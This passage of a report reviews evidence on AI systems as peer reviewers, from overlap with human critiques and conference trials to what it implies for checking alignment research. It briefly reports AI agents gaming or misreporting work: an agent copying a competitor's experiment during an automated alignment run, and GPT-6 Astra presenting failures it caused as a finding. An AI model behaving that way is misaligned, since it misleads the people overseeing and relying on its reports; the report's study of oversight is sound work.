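Even a reviewer with perfect judgment would often disagree with decisions as variable as these. Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent decisions can also be wrong. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree with each other without choosing the best papers. Similarly, an AI reviewer could match human verdicts by sharing human biases.

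### GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers in 2023

Comparing individual criticisms is more informative. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another machine-learning conference. The table shows the share of GPT-4's comments that a given human reviewer also made, and the share of one human reviewer's comments that another also made.

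| Papers | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and related journals | 30.9% | 28.6% |
| ICLR, all papers | 39.2% | 35.3% |
| ICLR, top 5% of accepted papers | 30.6% | 23.5% |
| ICLR, rejected papers | 47.1% | 43.8% |

Two reviewers who make only generic comments could make many of the same ones without understanding the paper. To test for this, Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's review of one paper with human reviews of another in the same field. The overlap fell from 30.9% to 0.4% for the journals and from 39.2% to 3.9% for ICLR, so most of the shared comments were specific to the paper under review.

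However, the overlap doesn't show how many of the human reviewers' points GPT-4 found. A model that made only a few obvious comments would have a high overlap, because human reviewers tend to make the same comments. For the journal papers, GPT-4 raised 32% of the points that three or more reviewers had made but only 11% of those that a single reviewer had made. Serious errors can easily be among the points that only one reviewer makes, since most reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment missed most of the major errors.

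GPT-4 was also about 11 times less likely than human reviewers to comment on whether the work was new, and about twice as likely to ask for experiments on more datasets.

The study probably understates how much a current model's comments would overlap with those of human reviewers. GPT-4 could not see figures and read only the beginning of long papers, or about half the text of the average journal paper. Liang and colleagues also took the papers from the journals' website, so GPT-4 probably read versions already revised to address some of the reviewers' objections.

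### The same passages but different criticisms

Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, using the reviews their 45 scientists had rated. They distinguished the part of the paper that a reviewer criticizes from the criticism itself. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that its colors are hard to tell apart, they criticize the same part for different reasons. The table shows what share of a human reviewer's criticisms other reviewers matched.

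| Compared with | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer repeated about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as another human did, even though it made about four criticisms and the average human made about nine. Three AI reviewers commented on most of the places the human reviewer had criticized, but missed more than half of the actual criticisms. They did match 59% of the criticisms that scientists had rated as correct, significant and well supported.

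The limit of five criticisms per AI review probably lowered these figures. When Kim and colleagues later raised GPT-5.4's limit from five to 15, it made about seven criticisms per paper instead of four and matched 42% of the humans' best criticisms instead of 27%.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the criticisms that a human had also made. The criticisms made only by AI were less often highly significant (58% against 64%).

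Nguyen and colleagues found a similar division in 70 machine-learning papers. On average, three AI review programs and the human reviewers criticized about seven of the same paragraphs in a paper. The AI programs alone criticized another 15, and the humans alone another nine. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole, so the difference in priorities that Liang and colleagues saw in GPT-4 persists in newer systems.

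### Replacing human reviewers on a panel

AI reviewers make the same criticisms as one another more often than human reviewers do, so a journal that replaced its whole panel with AI reviewers would get less varied criticism. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms were the same in about 21% of pairs from two AI models and about 3% of pairs from two humans.

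The 3% is a share of pairs, so it is compatible with the 25.8% above. Two reviewers who each make nine criticisms produce 81 pairs of criticisms. If they share two criticisms, only 2.5% of the pairs match, but each reviewer has repeated 22% of the other's list. Shorter lists also raise the share of matching pairs. Two identical lists of five criticisms match in 5 of 25 pairs (20%), while identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81 (11%). Some of the gap between 21% and 3% therefore comes from the AI reviewers' shorter lists.

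The figure for humans is also imprecise. An AI judge compared the criticisms, and in a test it wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that were different. Kim and colleagues corrected for this, but the true figure for humans could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. The figure for AI models is clearly higher, at 16% to 25%.

To see what this would mean for authors, Kim and colleagues assembled panels from the existing reviews of 53 papers. The table gives averages per paper. A "unique" criticism is one that no other reviewer on the panel made, and a "useful" one is correct, significant and well supported.

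| Panel | All criticisms | Unique | Unique and useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 11.5 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

Replacing one of the three human reviewers with an AI reviewer did not change the number of unique and useful criticisms, and it gave the author fewer poor ones to read. Replacing all three humans cut the number of unique and useful criticisms by more than half.

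The "unique" column exaggerates the loss, however, because it leaves out criticisms that reviewers share, which an author still benefits from reading once. If two or three reviewers made each shared criticism, the three AIs together raised roughly six to eight different points per paper, and the three humans raised 16 to 19. The humans still covered much more, partly because they had no limit on the number of criticisms.

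An editor should also be careful about treating agreement among AI reviewers as confirmation that a criticism is right. The three models came from different companies, but they tend to notice the same things and may share the same misunderstandings. Agreement among three people working independently is probably stronger evidence.

### Whether weaker papers draw more criticism

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers find more wrong with papers that people consider weak. From papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, they picked groups of strong and weak papers by four standards and counted the comments that each AI reviewer made.

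They pair weak papers with strong ones and measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the weak paper drew more comments. Suppose two weak papers draw 20 and 12 comments and two strong ones draw 15 and 10. The weak paper has more comments in three of the four possible pairs, so the accuracy is 75%. Ties count as half, and a reviewer whose comments were unrelated to quality would average 50%.

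The best system, GPT-5.5 in the OpenAIReview program, reached 83% accuracy. It averaged about 22 comments on weak papers and 16 on strong ones. Its accuracy depended on how the researchers defined quality.

| Strong papers | Weak papers | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most citations per year | Rejected and never formally published | 87% |
| Accepted and singled out for an award or special presentation | Rejected | 66% |
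| Highest reviewer scores | Lowest reviewer scores | 94% |
| Best on awards, citations and scores combined | Rejected, never published and lowest scores | 84% |

Each group had only about ten papers, so these figures are rough. The true value behind the 66% could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, a range that includes chance level.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that all four standards are noisy, and the NeurIPS experiments show how noisy the conference's choices are. In 2021, the two committees made a total of 54 selections for special presentation, and in 26 of these cases the other committee rejected the paper. An AI reviewer could therefore judge papers well and still score poorly when compared with the conference's choices.

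Citations have similar problems. Among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations also depend on a topic's popularity, and a paper with a serious error can still be cited often.

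However, the test was easy in that it compared papers from opposite ends of the range. Conferences most need help telling middling papers apart, which is harder. The papers' reviews and decisions had also been public for years, so the models may have learned how people judged some of the papers.

Sloppy writing in the weak papers doesn't seem to explain the result, because the OpenAIReview comments rated major or moderate tracked paper quality, while those rated minor tracked it poorly. But the test didn't check whether the comments were correct. Counting comments also gives a fatal error the same weight as a moderate one, so a paper with one broken proof and no other faults would look strong.

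### Whether AI-assisted reviews favor AI-assisted papers

King and Worthington tested for a bias toward AI-written text, which could also distort peer review when both authors and reviewers use language models. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for this bias in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and called the text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. Most of their analysis therefore concerns people who had help from a model, not AI reviewers working alone.

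AI-assisted reviews at first seemed to clearly favor AI-assisted papers. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, they scored these papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, on a scale from 1 to 10, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher. The 0.38-point difference remained after accounting for each paper's subject area.

But AI-assisted papers may differ from other papers in ways that subject area doesn't capture. The researchers therefore compared scores within each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra generosity toward AI-assisted papers shrank to about 0.10 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

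Most of the apparent favoritism of AI-assisted reviews toward AI-assisted papers came from leniency toward weak papers in general. When another human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews did. Strong papers received almost the same scores from both. AI-assisted papers benefited from this leniency more often because they made up 6.2% of the weak group but only 2.2% of the strong one.

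Sharma and colleagues repeated the within-paper comparison at each of four quality levels and found no significant favoritism toward AI-assisted papers. But each level had only 29 to 173 of these papers, so the comparison could have missed a modest preference. A less strict analysis, which compared scores across different papers, still showed about 0.5 points of extra generosity toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality. The evidence is therefore against strong favoritism but doesn't rule out a small amount.

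The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of ICLR papers from 2025. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because it might have been trained on the original reviews. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, however human reviewers rated it. Because its scores varied so little, they were of little use for sorting papers and would inevitably look most generous for the weakest ones.

GPT-4o was lenient in some roles but stricter than the conference when making final decisions. When the researchers gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide on each, it accepted 44 (19%). The conference had accepted 107 (47%), including all 44 that GPT-4o accepted.

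## Trials at conferences and with authors

GPT-4o made its decisions on ICLR papers after the conference was over, so they affected nobody. Biswas and colleagues gave AI reviews to people who were still deciding which papers to accept. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, reviewed its submissions between August and November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review. King and Worthington call this the largest deployment so far.

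### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. In the first phase, each paper had at least two human reviews and the AI review. Senior committee members could use all of these reviews when deciding which papers to send to a second phase, where more people reviewed each paper and its authors could respond. The AI reviewer did not replace any human reviewer, and it gave no score or recommendation.

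OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews. In early tests it misread equations and tables in PDF files, so Biswas and colleagues also gave it a text version of each paper with the equations and tables written out. They first ran the five main stages on 30% of the papers and inspected the results by hand. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or details that revealed an author's identity, and people examined the reviews it flagged. The second model had no access to the papers, so it could not catch a mistaken criticism.

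The whole run took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. OpenAI covered the cost by donating computing credits. A check of 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews found no invented references and only one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong conference.

### How authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews

Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any human or AI review they had received or worked with. They returned 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2. The table shows the differences between the average ratings of AI and human reviews on eight of the nine qualities compared.

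| Quality | Rated better | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors accurately | AI | 0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggests useful improvements to the presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggests useful improvements to the research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Is thorough | AI | 0.48 |
| Avoids overemphasizing minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | Human | 0.22 |
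| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

These ratings fit a reviewer that makes many criticisms, and so finds more real errors but also raises more false alarms and trivial points.

The sizes of the differences are less reliable because a different mix of people rated each kind of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and everyone else rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, although nobody preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found that authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and committee members did.

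Authors may also have resented the human reviews more because only those came with scores and recommendations. This can't be the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But authors submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews, so at most 2.5% of the papers are represented. If satisfied people were twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied people, the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied people would be about 1.3 to 1, not 2.7 to 1. Dissatisfied people could also have been the more likely to respond, because annoyed people often answer surveys too.

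Of the reviewers and committee members who responded, 46.6% said the AI review had found problems that a human reviewer would struggle to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. The AI review changed how 13.8% of them judged the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. An AI review can be useful without changing a reviewer's judgment, because the reviewer may already have noticed the main problems or may think an error the AI found is easy to fix.

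In written comments, people most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into specific revisions. The most common complaint was that the reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others said the reviews were too long, focused too much on minor issues or misread the paper.

### Feedback to authors before the deadline

At other conferences, organizers offered AI feedback only to authors, who could correct their papers before submitting them. Google's Paper Assistant Tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers for the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) and International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Jayaram and colleagues report what authors said in surveys afterward.

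| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or wholly factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a substantial gap in theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | – | 31% |
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |

Some of the errors were serious. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said the tool had found a subtle but fatal bug in his algorithm, which he fixed in time. Another author had to change or add seven or eight pages after the tool found a simple mistake the team had overlooked for months.

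Jayaram and colleagues think the tool found more gaps at ICML because ICML authors are less used to writing rigorous proofs than theoretical computer scientists. However, an hour of work is a rough measure of severity. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University described an error that was easy to fix but took two hours to write up.

Over 40% of the STOC respondents did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet nearly all found it helpful. Authors can tolerate many false alarms because they know their own proofs and can often dismiss a mistaken objection quickly. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the tool would be equally useful to editors or outside readers, who would need much longer to check the same objections.

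The published figures for ICML also conflict. The conference's own account, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 869 responses instead of 733 and says that 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, not 90.7%. Leaving out some of the 869 responses cannot explain the difference because, if everyone answered the question, 73.3% of 869 is about 637 satisfied authors, fewer than the roughly 665 that make up 90.7% of 733. The higher figure may include people who chose a more lukewarm answer. Both accounts give the same figures for gaps in theory and new experiments.

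According to the conference's account, the 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory. The tool reviewed about 4,500 ICML papers, and fewer than one in five led to a response. If theory papers drew responses at the same rate as the others, and no non-respondents had a substantial gap to fix, the true share would be 6% to 7%. The share is probably higher, but the survey can't show by how much.

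Google later offered updated versions of the tool to authors at NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027. In *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues say the NeurIPS version had better search tools to reduce false claims. The only survey result from NeurIPS is in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026), which says 54.4% of respondents "reported an improvement in performance". It doesn't explain whether "performance" refers to the tool or to something in the authors' papers.

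### Unrequested feedback on 31,020 preprints

Authors who ask for feedback shortly before a deadline are unusually willing to act on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI feedback that authors had not requested. The study randomly chose about half of 31,020 preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024 to receive feedback. Their authors got an email with a link to a private page containing a review, suggested titles and a grammar check, while the other authors got nothing.

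In the following month, authors in the feedback group posted 12.55% more revised versions than the control group, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Authors often revise preprints without prompting, but few do so in a given month. Many may never have opened the link, and the feedback arrived one to five months after they had posted the paper, when some had probably moved on to other work.

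Random assignment makes it likely that the emails caused the extra revisions, but the criticisms in them may not have been the reason. Even an email with no feedback might have reminded some authors to post a revision they had already planned. Wang and colleagues argue against this explanation, partly because authors who were sent the emails tended to make more substantive changes, though that analysis was exploratory. The researchers did not check whether the revisions corrected errors.

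### AI comments on reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025

AI can also help reviewers improve their own reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) tested this in a randomized trial at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a program based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could post suggestions that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see.

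The program checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The program flagged the paper's results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 18,946 received it. Most of the others needed no changes, and some had suggestions that failed automated quality checks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. This comparison isn't strictly randomized, because it leaves out the selected reviews that received no feedback. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

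Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't apply to all the reviews that received feedback. Across the whole trial, being selected for feedback made reviews an average of 14 words longer and authors' replies 48 words (6%) longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

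The trial provides little evidence about finding errors in papers, because the program was not supposed to add new criticisms. The program also rarely corrected a reviewer's misunderstanding, since it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. It usually asked for more detail. For example, when one reviewer wrote that ICLR might not be a suitable venue for a paper, it asked the reviewer to explain why. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the trial. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but questioned how much substance the suggestions added.

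### Reviewers with access to a language model

Many reviewers now use language models when reviewing, whether or not the conference allows it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy prohibited language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

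The policy had almost no effect on decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores differed by 0.01 points. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when reviewers could use a model. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, rated these reviews slightly higher.

Reviewers often broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one prohibited use. But far more of the second group, 91.5%, reported using a model, so rule-breaking probably doesn't explain why the policies had so little effect. A more likely reason is that most permitted uses had little to do with whether a paper was sound. The results don't show what would happen if reviewers could openly ask a model to look for errors.

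An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 comes closer to answering that question. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without assistance, with a language model and minimal guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance. The model is built into the reviewing website, which records every exchange. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. The experiment includes only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part, so the results may not apply to people who distrust AI. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

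### User votes on OpenAIReview

Outside conferences, Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview, which used Claude Opus 4.6, on a public website. Over 13 weeks it produced 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users could like or dislike each comment, and they gave 407 likes and 283 dislikes.

Those votes cover only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments that users saw. A language model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions. The model classified 109 of the disliked comments (38.5%) as false alarms, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable demands for detail. Another 63 seemed to be correct criticisms that the user had dismissed.

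The 109 false alarms are about 16% of all comments that drew a vote, close to the 17% of flags that people rejected in *To Err Is Human*. The similarity may be a coincidence, because users chose which comments to vote on and could like a comment that was wrong. Users also marked 1,348 comments as resolved, but many were probably using the button to dismiss comments rather than to show that they had fixed the problem. They resolved 41% of the comments they disliked and only 24% of those they liked.

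### Why users cannot count missed errors

Authors are well placed to recognize a real error once someone points it out, but they can't report one that both they and the AI reviewer missed. Suppose two tools each review 100 papers, and every paper has three serious errors. One tool finds one error in each paper and misses 200 in total, while the other finds two in each and misses 100. Both groups of authors will probably call the feedback very helpful, because it saved them from a serious mistake. If a tool finds no errors, authors can't tell whether the paper is sound or the tool missed something.

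Reviewers are only slightly better placed to judge what an AI review missed. Of the AAAI-26 respondents, 49.4% said the AI review had missed points that a human would have caught, but they could base this only on problems that they or other people had noticed.

A conference could measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting some in a few papers whose authors agree to it. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. If NeurIPS added such papers to its three groups, it could compare how often reviewers found the errors with and without a language model, which none of these trials has measured during real reviewing. But the organizers would have to keep the altered papers out of the proceedings, and reviewers would spend time on papers that nobody intended to publish.

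## What the evidence shows about judging alignment research

Most tests of AI reviewers used papers on medicine, machine learning, mathematics, psychology or astrophysics. The large benchmarks may include some alignment papers among their machine-learning papers, but they don't give a separate detection rate for them. Estimating how well AI reviewers would judge alignment research therefore means working out which of the skills tested in other fields that task requires.

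The evidence on judging alignment research varies with how people can check the work. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates research that experiments or formal methods can test from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. The evidence on AI reviewers is strongest for mathematics, weaker for experiments and weakest for conceptual argument.

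### Experiments, mathematics and conceptual argument

Experimental alignment research studies how AI models behave and what happens inside them. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Such papers describe a training procedure, comparisons and tables of scores, as other machine-learning papers do, so an AI reviewer that catches mismatched numbers and misdescribed methods in those papers should catch them here too. It will also miss the same kinds of bugs in code it cannot see.

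Alignment experiments often measure things that nobody has defined precisely. Researchers can count deaths in a clinical trial, but to study deception they have to decide what counts as deceiving. A reviewer must judge whether that decision was sensible, and few benchmarks test this judgment.

Mathematical alignment researchers prove theorems about questions such as how an agent should reason when it can't work out every consequence of what it knows. Checking proofs is among the best-supported skills of current models. In MathErrataBench, GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious errors. It may find a smaller share of errors in alignment theory, which has a much smaller literature than numerical analysis.

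A correct proof can also rest on a bad definition. Suppose a paper defines an agent as safe if it never takes an action that it predicts will cause harm, and proves that a certain training method always produces safe agents. The proof may be correct, but an agent that never predicts harm counts as safe whatever it does. Mathematics can't settle whether a definition captures what people care about, and for this kind of reason Carlsmith classes attempts to formalize ideas like agency as conceptual research.

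Conceptual alignment research includes descriptions of how AI could become dangerous, overall safety strategies, and proposals that nobody can test yet. An AI reviewer can look for contradictions and unsupported steps in this work, as in any paper, but the most important question is often whether a premise is true or a risk has been overlooked. Carlsmith says people think and argue about such questions and reach a view, but never get to see the answer. He thinks humans have a weak record of settling questions like these in philosophy and futurism.

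Without a known answer, researchers can't measure how often reviewers catch errors. As a partial remedy, Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether AI help lets people find them. He thinks this could work because philosophers agree fairly well on what makes an objection forceful, even when they disagree on the big questions. The test would measure whether reviewers notice broken arguments, but not whether they notice false premises that most experts believe.

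Reviewers of conceptual work also have to judge its importance, and respondents at AAAI-26 complained most often that AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. Some conceptual work becomes easier to check over time. For example, Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on deceptive models, which were once a purely theoretical concern.

### An invented paper on reducing deception

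Suppose a team writes a paper claiming that its training method reduces deception. The team tests a language model in 1,000 simulated sales conversations in which a lie would help close the sale. The model makes a false statement in 300 conversations before the training and in 120 afterward. The paper has four flaws.

- Wrong number: The abstract says deception fell by 80%, but a drop from 300 to 120 is 60%.
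- Missing control: The method trains the model on 5,000 extra conversations. The team compares the result with the original model, but not with a copy trained on 5,000 ordinary conversations, so any extra training might have had the same effect.
- Poor measure: The team counts only false statements. Asked whether a used car has been in an accident, the trained model replies that the car passed its inspection last month. This is true, but it is meant to mislead.
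- Overbroad conclusion: The paper says the method "makes language models honest", although the team tested one model in one kind of conversation.

An AI reviewer would very probably find the wrong number, which is a percentage that a program can recompute instantly. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on machine-learning papers, the best systems caught 91% of the planted numerical errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI reviewer would notice the missing control. AI reviewers are worse at noticing omissions than contradictions, but the best ones found nearly all the planted errors in reports of clinical trials, where a standard checklist covers the common mistakes. A reviewer told to ask what else could explain the result would probably request some control, but to request the right one, it would have to notice that the new method also gave the model more training.

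No detection rate applies directly to the poor measure, because software can't easily plant a flaw that runs through a whole experiment. The nearest evidence is from *SciReview*, where GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors that experts had planted. Those experts knew what each error was, but specialists in alignment research may disagree about whether a measure is adequate. A reviewer can also object to almost any measure of deception, so an editor would need to know both how often the reviewer objects and how often the objections are justified.

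AI reviewers catch overbroad conclusions inconsistently. In MathErrataBench, models found on average 35% of the passages that overstated the mathematics. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the stronger systems caught 81% of the blatant general errors in machine learning, some of which were exaggerated claims. The claim about honesty is blatant enough that a current model would probably flag it. A model might miss a subtler version, such as "reduces deception in sales conversations", which still depends on the results applying to other models.

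The most serious flaw is also the one with the least evidence. The paper's main claim still holds if 80% is corrected to 60%. But if the trained model has merely replaced lies with misleading truths, the method may have made deception harder to detect, and the paper would encourage developers to use it.

A reviewer that sees only the paper would also miss problems in how the team did the work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which AI agents did alignment research and improved a score step by step. The human researcher at first reported that the run had gone well. Check-ins during the run gave a more complicated picture, and one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's. A list of final scores would not show this, so reviewers of AI-written research may need the logs and code too.

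### FindTheFlaws and earlier tests of AI critics

Alignment researchers have studied AI criticism as a way to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check unaided. They call such supervision scalable oversight. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code, partly on programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. Both projects used shorter and simpler material than a research paper.

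FindTheFlaws is a set of harder tests built for research on oversight. It contains answers and arguments about medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts marked or verified the errors in them. Some are mistakes a model made when answering difficult medical questions. Others are mistakes a model inserted and experts then revised to mislead non-specialists.

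Recchia and colleagues asked five models to say whether a solution was correct or flawed and, if it was flawed, to identify the same error that experts had. Some models did well on the first task and badly on the second. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at explaining what was wrong.

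People had the same difficulty in some fields. The table shows how human experts did on the same test. For surgery, it gives the majority view of three clinicians.

| Material | Correct verdict | Identified the listed error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical questions | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Legal arguments | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Surgical arguments | 91.1% | 84.6% |
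| Arguments about Lojban grammar | 92.3% | 86.7% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the first covers both sound and flawed material and the second covers only flawed material. An AI judge also decided whether two descriptions of an error matched. Even so, the low figures in the second column show that experts who reject the same argument often do so for different reasons. Developers of a training method meant to prevent deception can repair a flaw only if they know what it is.

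The hardest arguments to judge were those that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. Human experts identified the listed error in 26.4% of these, and the models also did much worse on them than on the other arguments about code. Alignment reviewers face a similar problem when a paper argues badly for a conclusion they already accept. They can't dismiss the paper by showing that its conclusion is false, so they have to find the faulty step.

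Recchia and colleagues gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution to the same mathematics or science question, and it found errors that models had missed when they saw only the flawed one. But a reviewer of new alignment research has no correct version to compare with.

Lojban was the only subject in which every model did clearly worse than human experts, possibly because models were trained on far less text about Lojban than about medicine or law. Alignment research is also a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work, which Carlsmith lists as an obstacle to automating it. But it is written in ordinary English and draws on machine learning, which models handle well, so the comparison with Lojban is only suggestive.

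FindTheFlaws also shows how a benchmark can leave out the hardest disagreements. At least two experts checked each of 4,843 sentences in its law, surgery and Lojban arguments. Only one expert objected to each of 890 sentences (18%), and Recchia and colleagues excluded these from the scoring. This is sensible when the aim is a reliable answer key, but in conceptual alignment research the contested sentences are often the ones that matter, and a test without them would make reviewing look easier than it is.

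The models tested date from early 2025 or before and are much weaker than current ones, so their scores provide little evidence of what AI reviewers can do now. The distinction between rejecting an argument and knowing what is wrong with it applies to models of any date. Recchia and colleagues also caution that a deceptive model might make different kinds of error from those in their tests.

### Epoch AI's tests of research judgment

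Judging research also requires a sense of what a good experiment looks like. Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's work, including planning research projects, to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that require judgment.

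GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same mistake could easily appear in an alignment paper. Such a paper would be internally consistent, since the failures really happened and the percentages would be right. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to ask why so many runs returned no answer.

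*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a further test in November. None of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

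That preference is a reason to worry about AI review, because a model that can't tell when someone else's work is better than its own may also approve weak work that resembles its own. But most of Epoch's tasks required models to produce research rather than find errors in it. A model could plan a poor experiment and still notice that another team's experiment lacks a control.

### The case that checking is easier than producing

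Many plans for automating alignment research assume that people can check work they could not have produced. In 2023, Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same claim about academic research in general.

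Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that AI systems that do alignment research don't have to be fully trustworthy from the start. Under this plan, the systems propose ideas, and people keep the good ones and use them to build better-aligned systems. Other researchers debated the plan in the comments.

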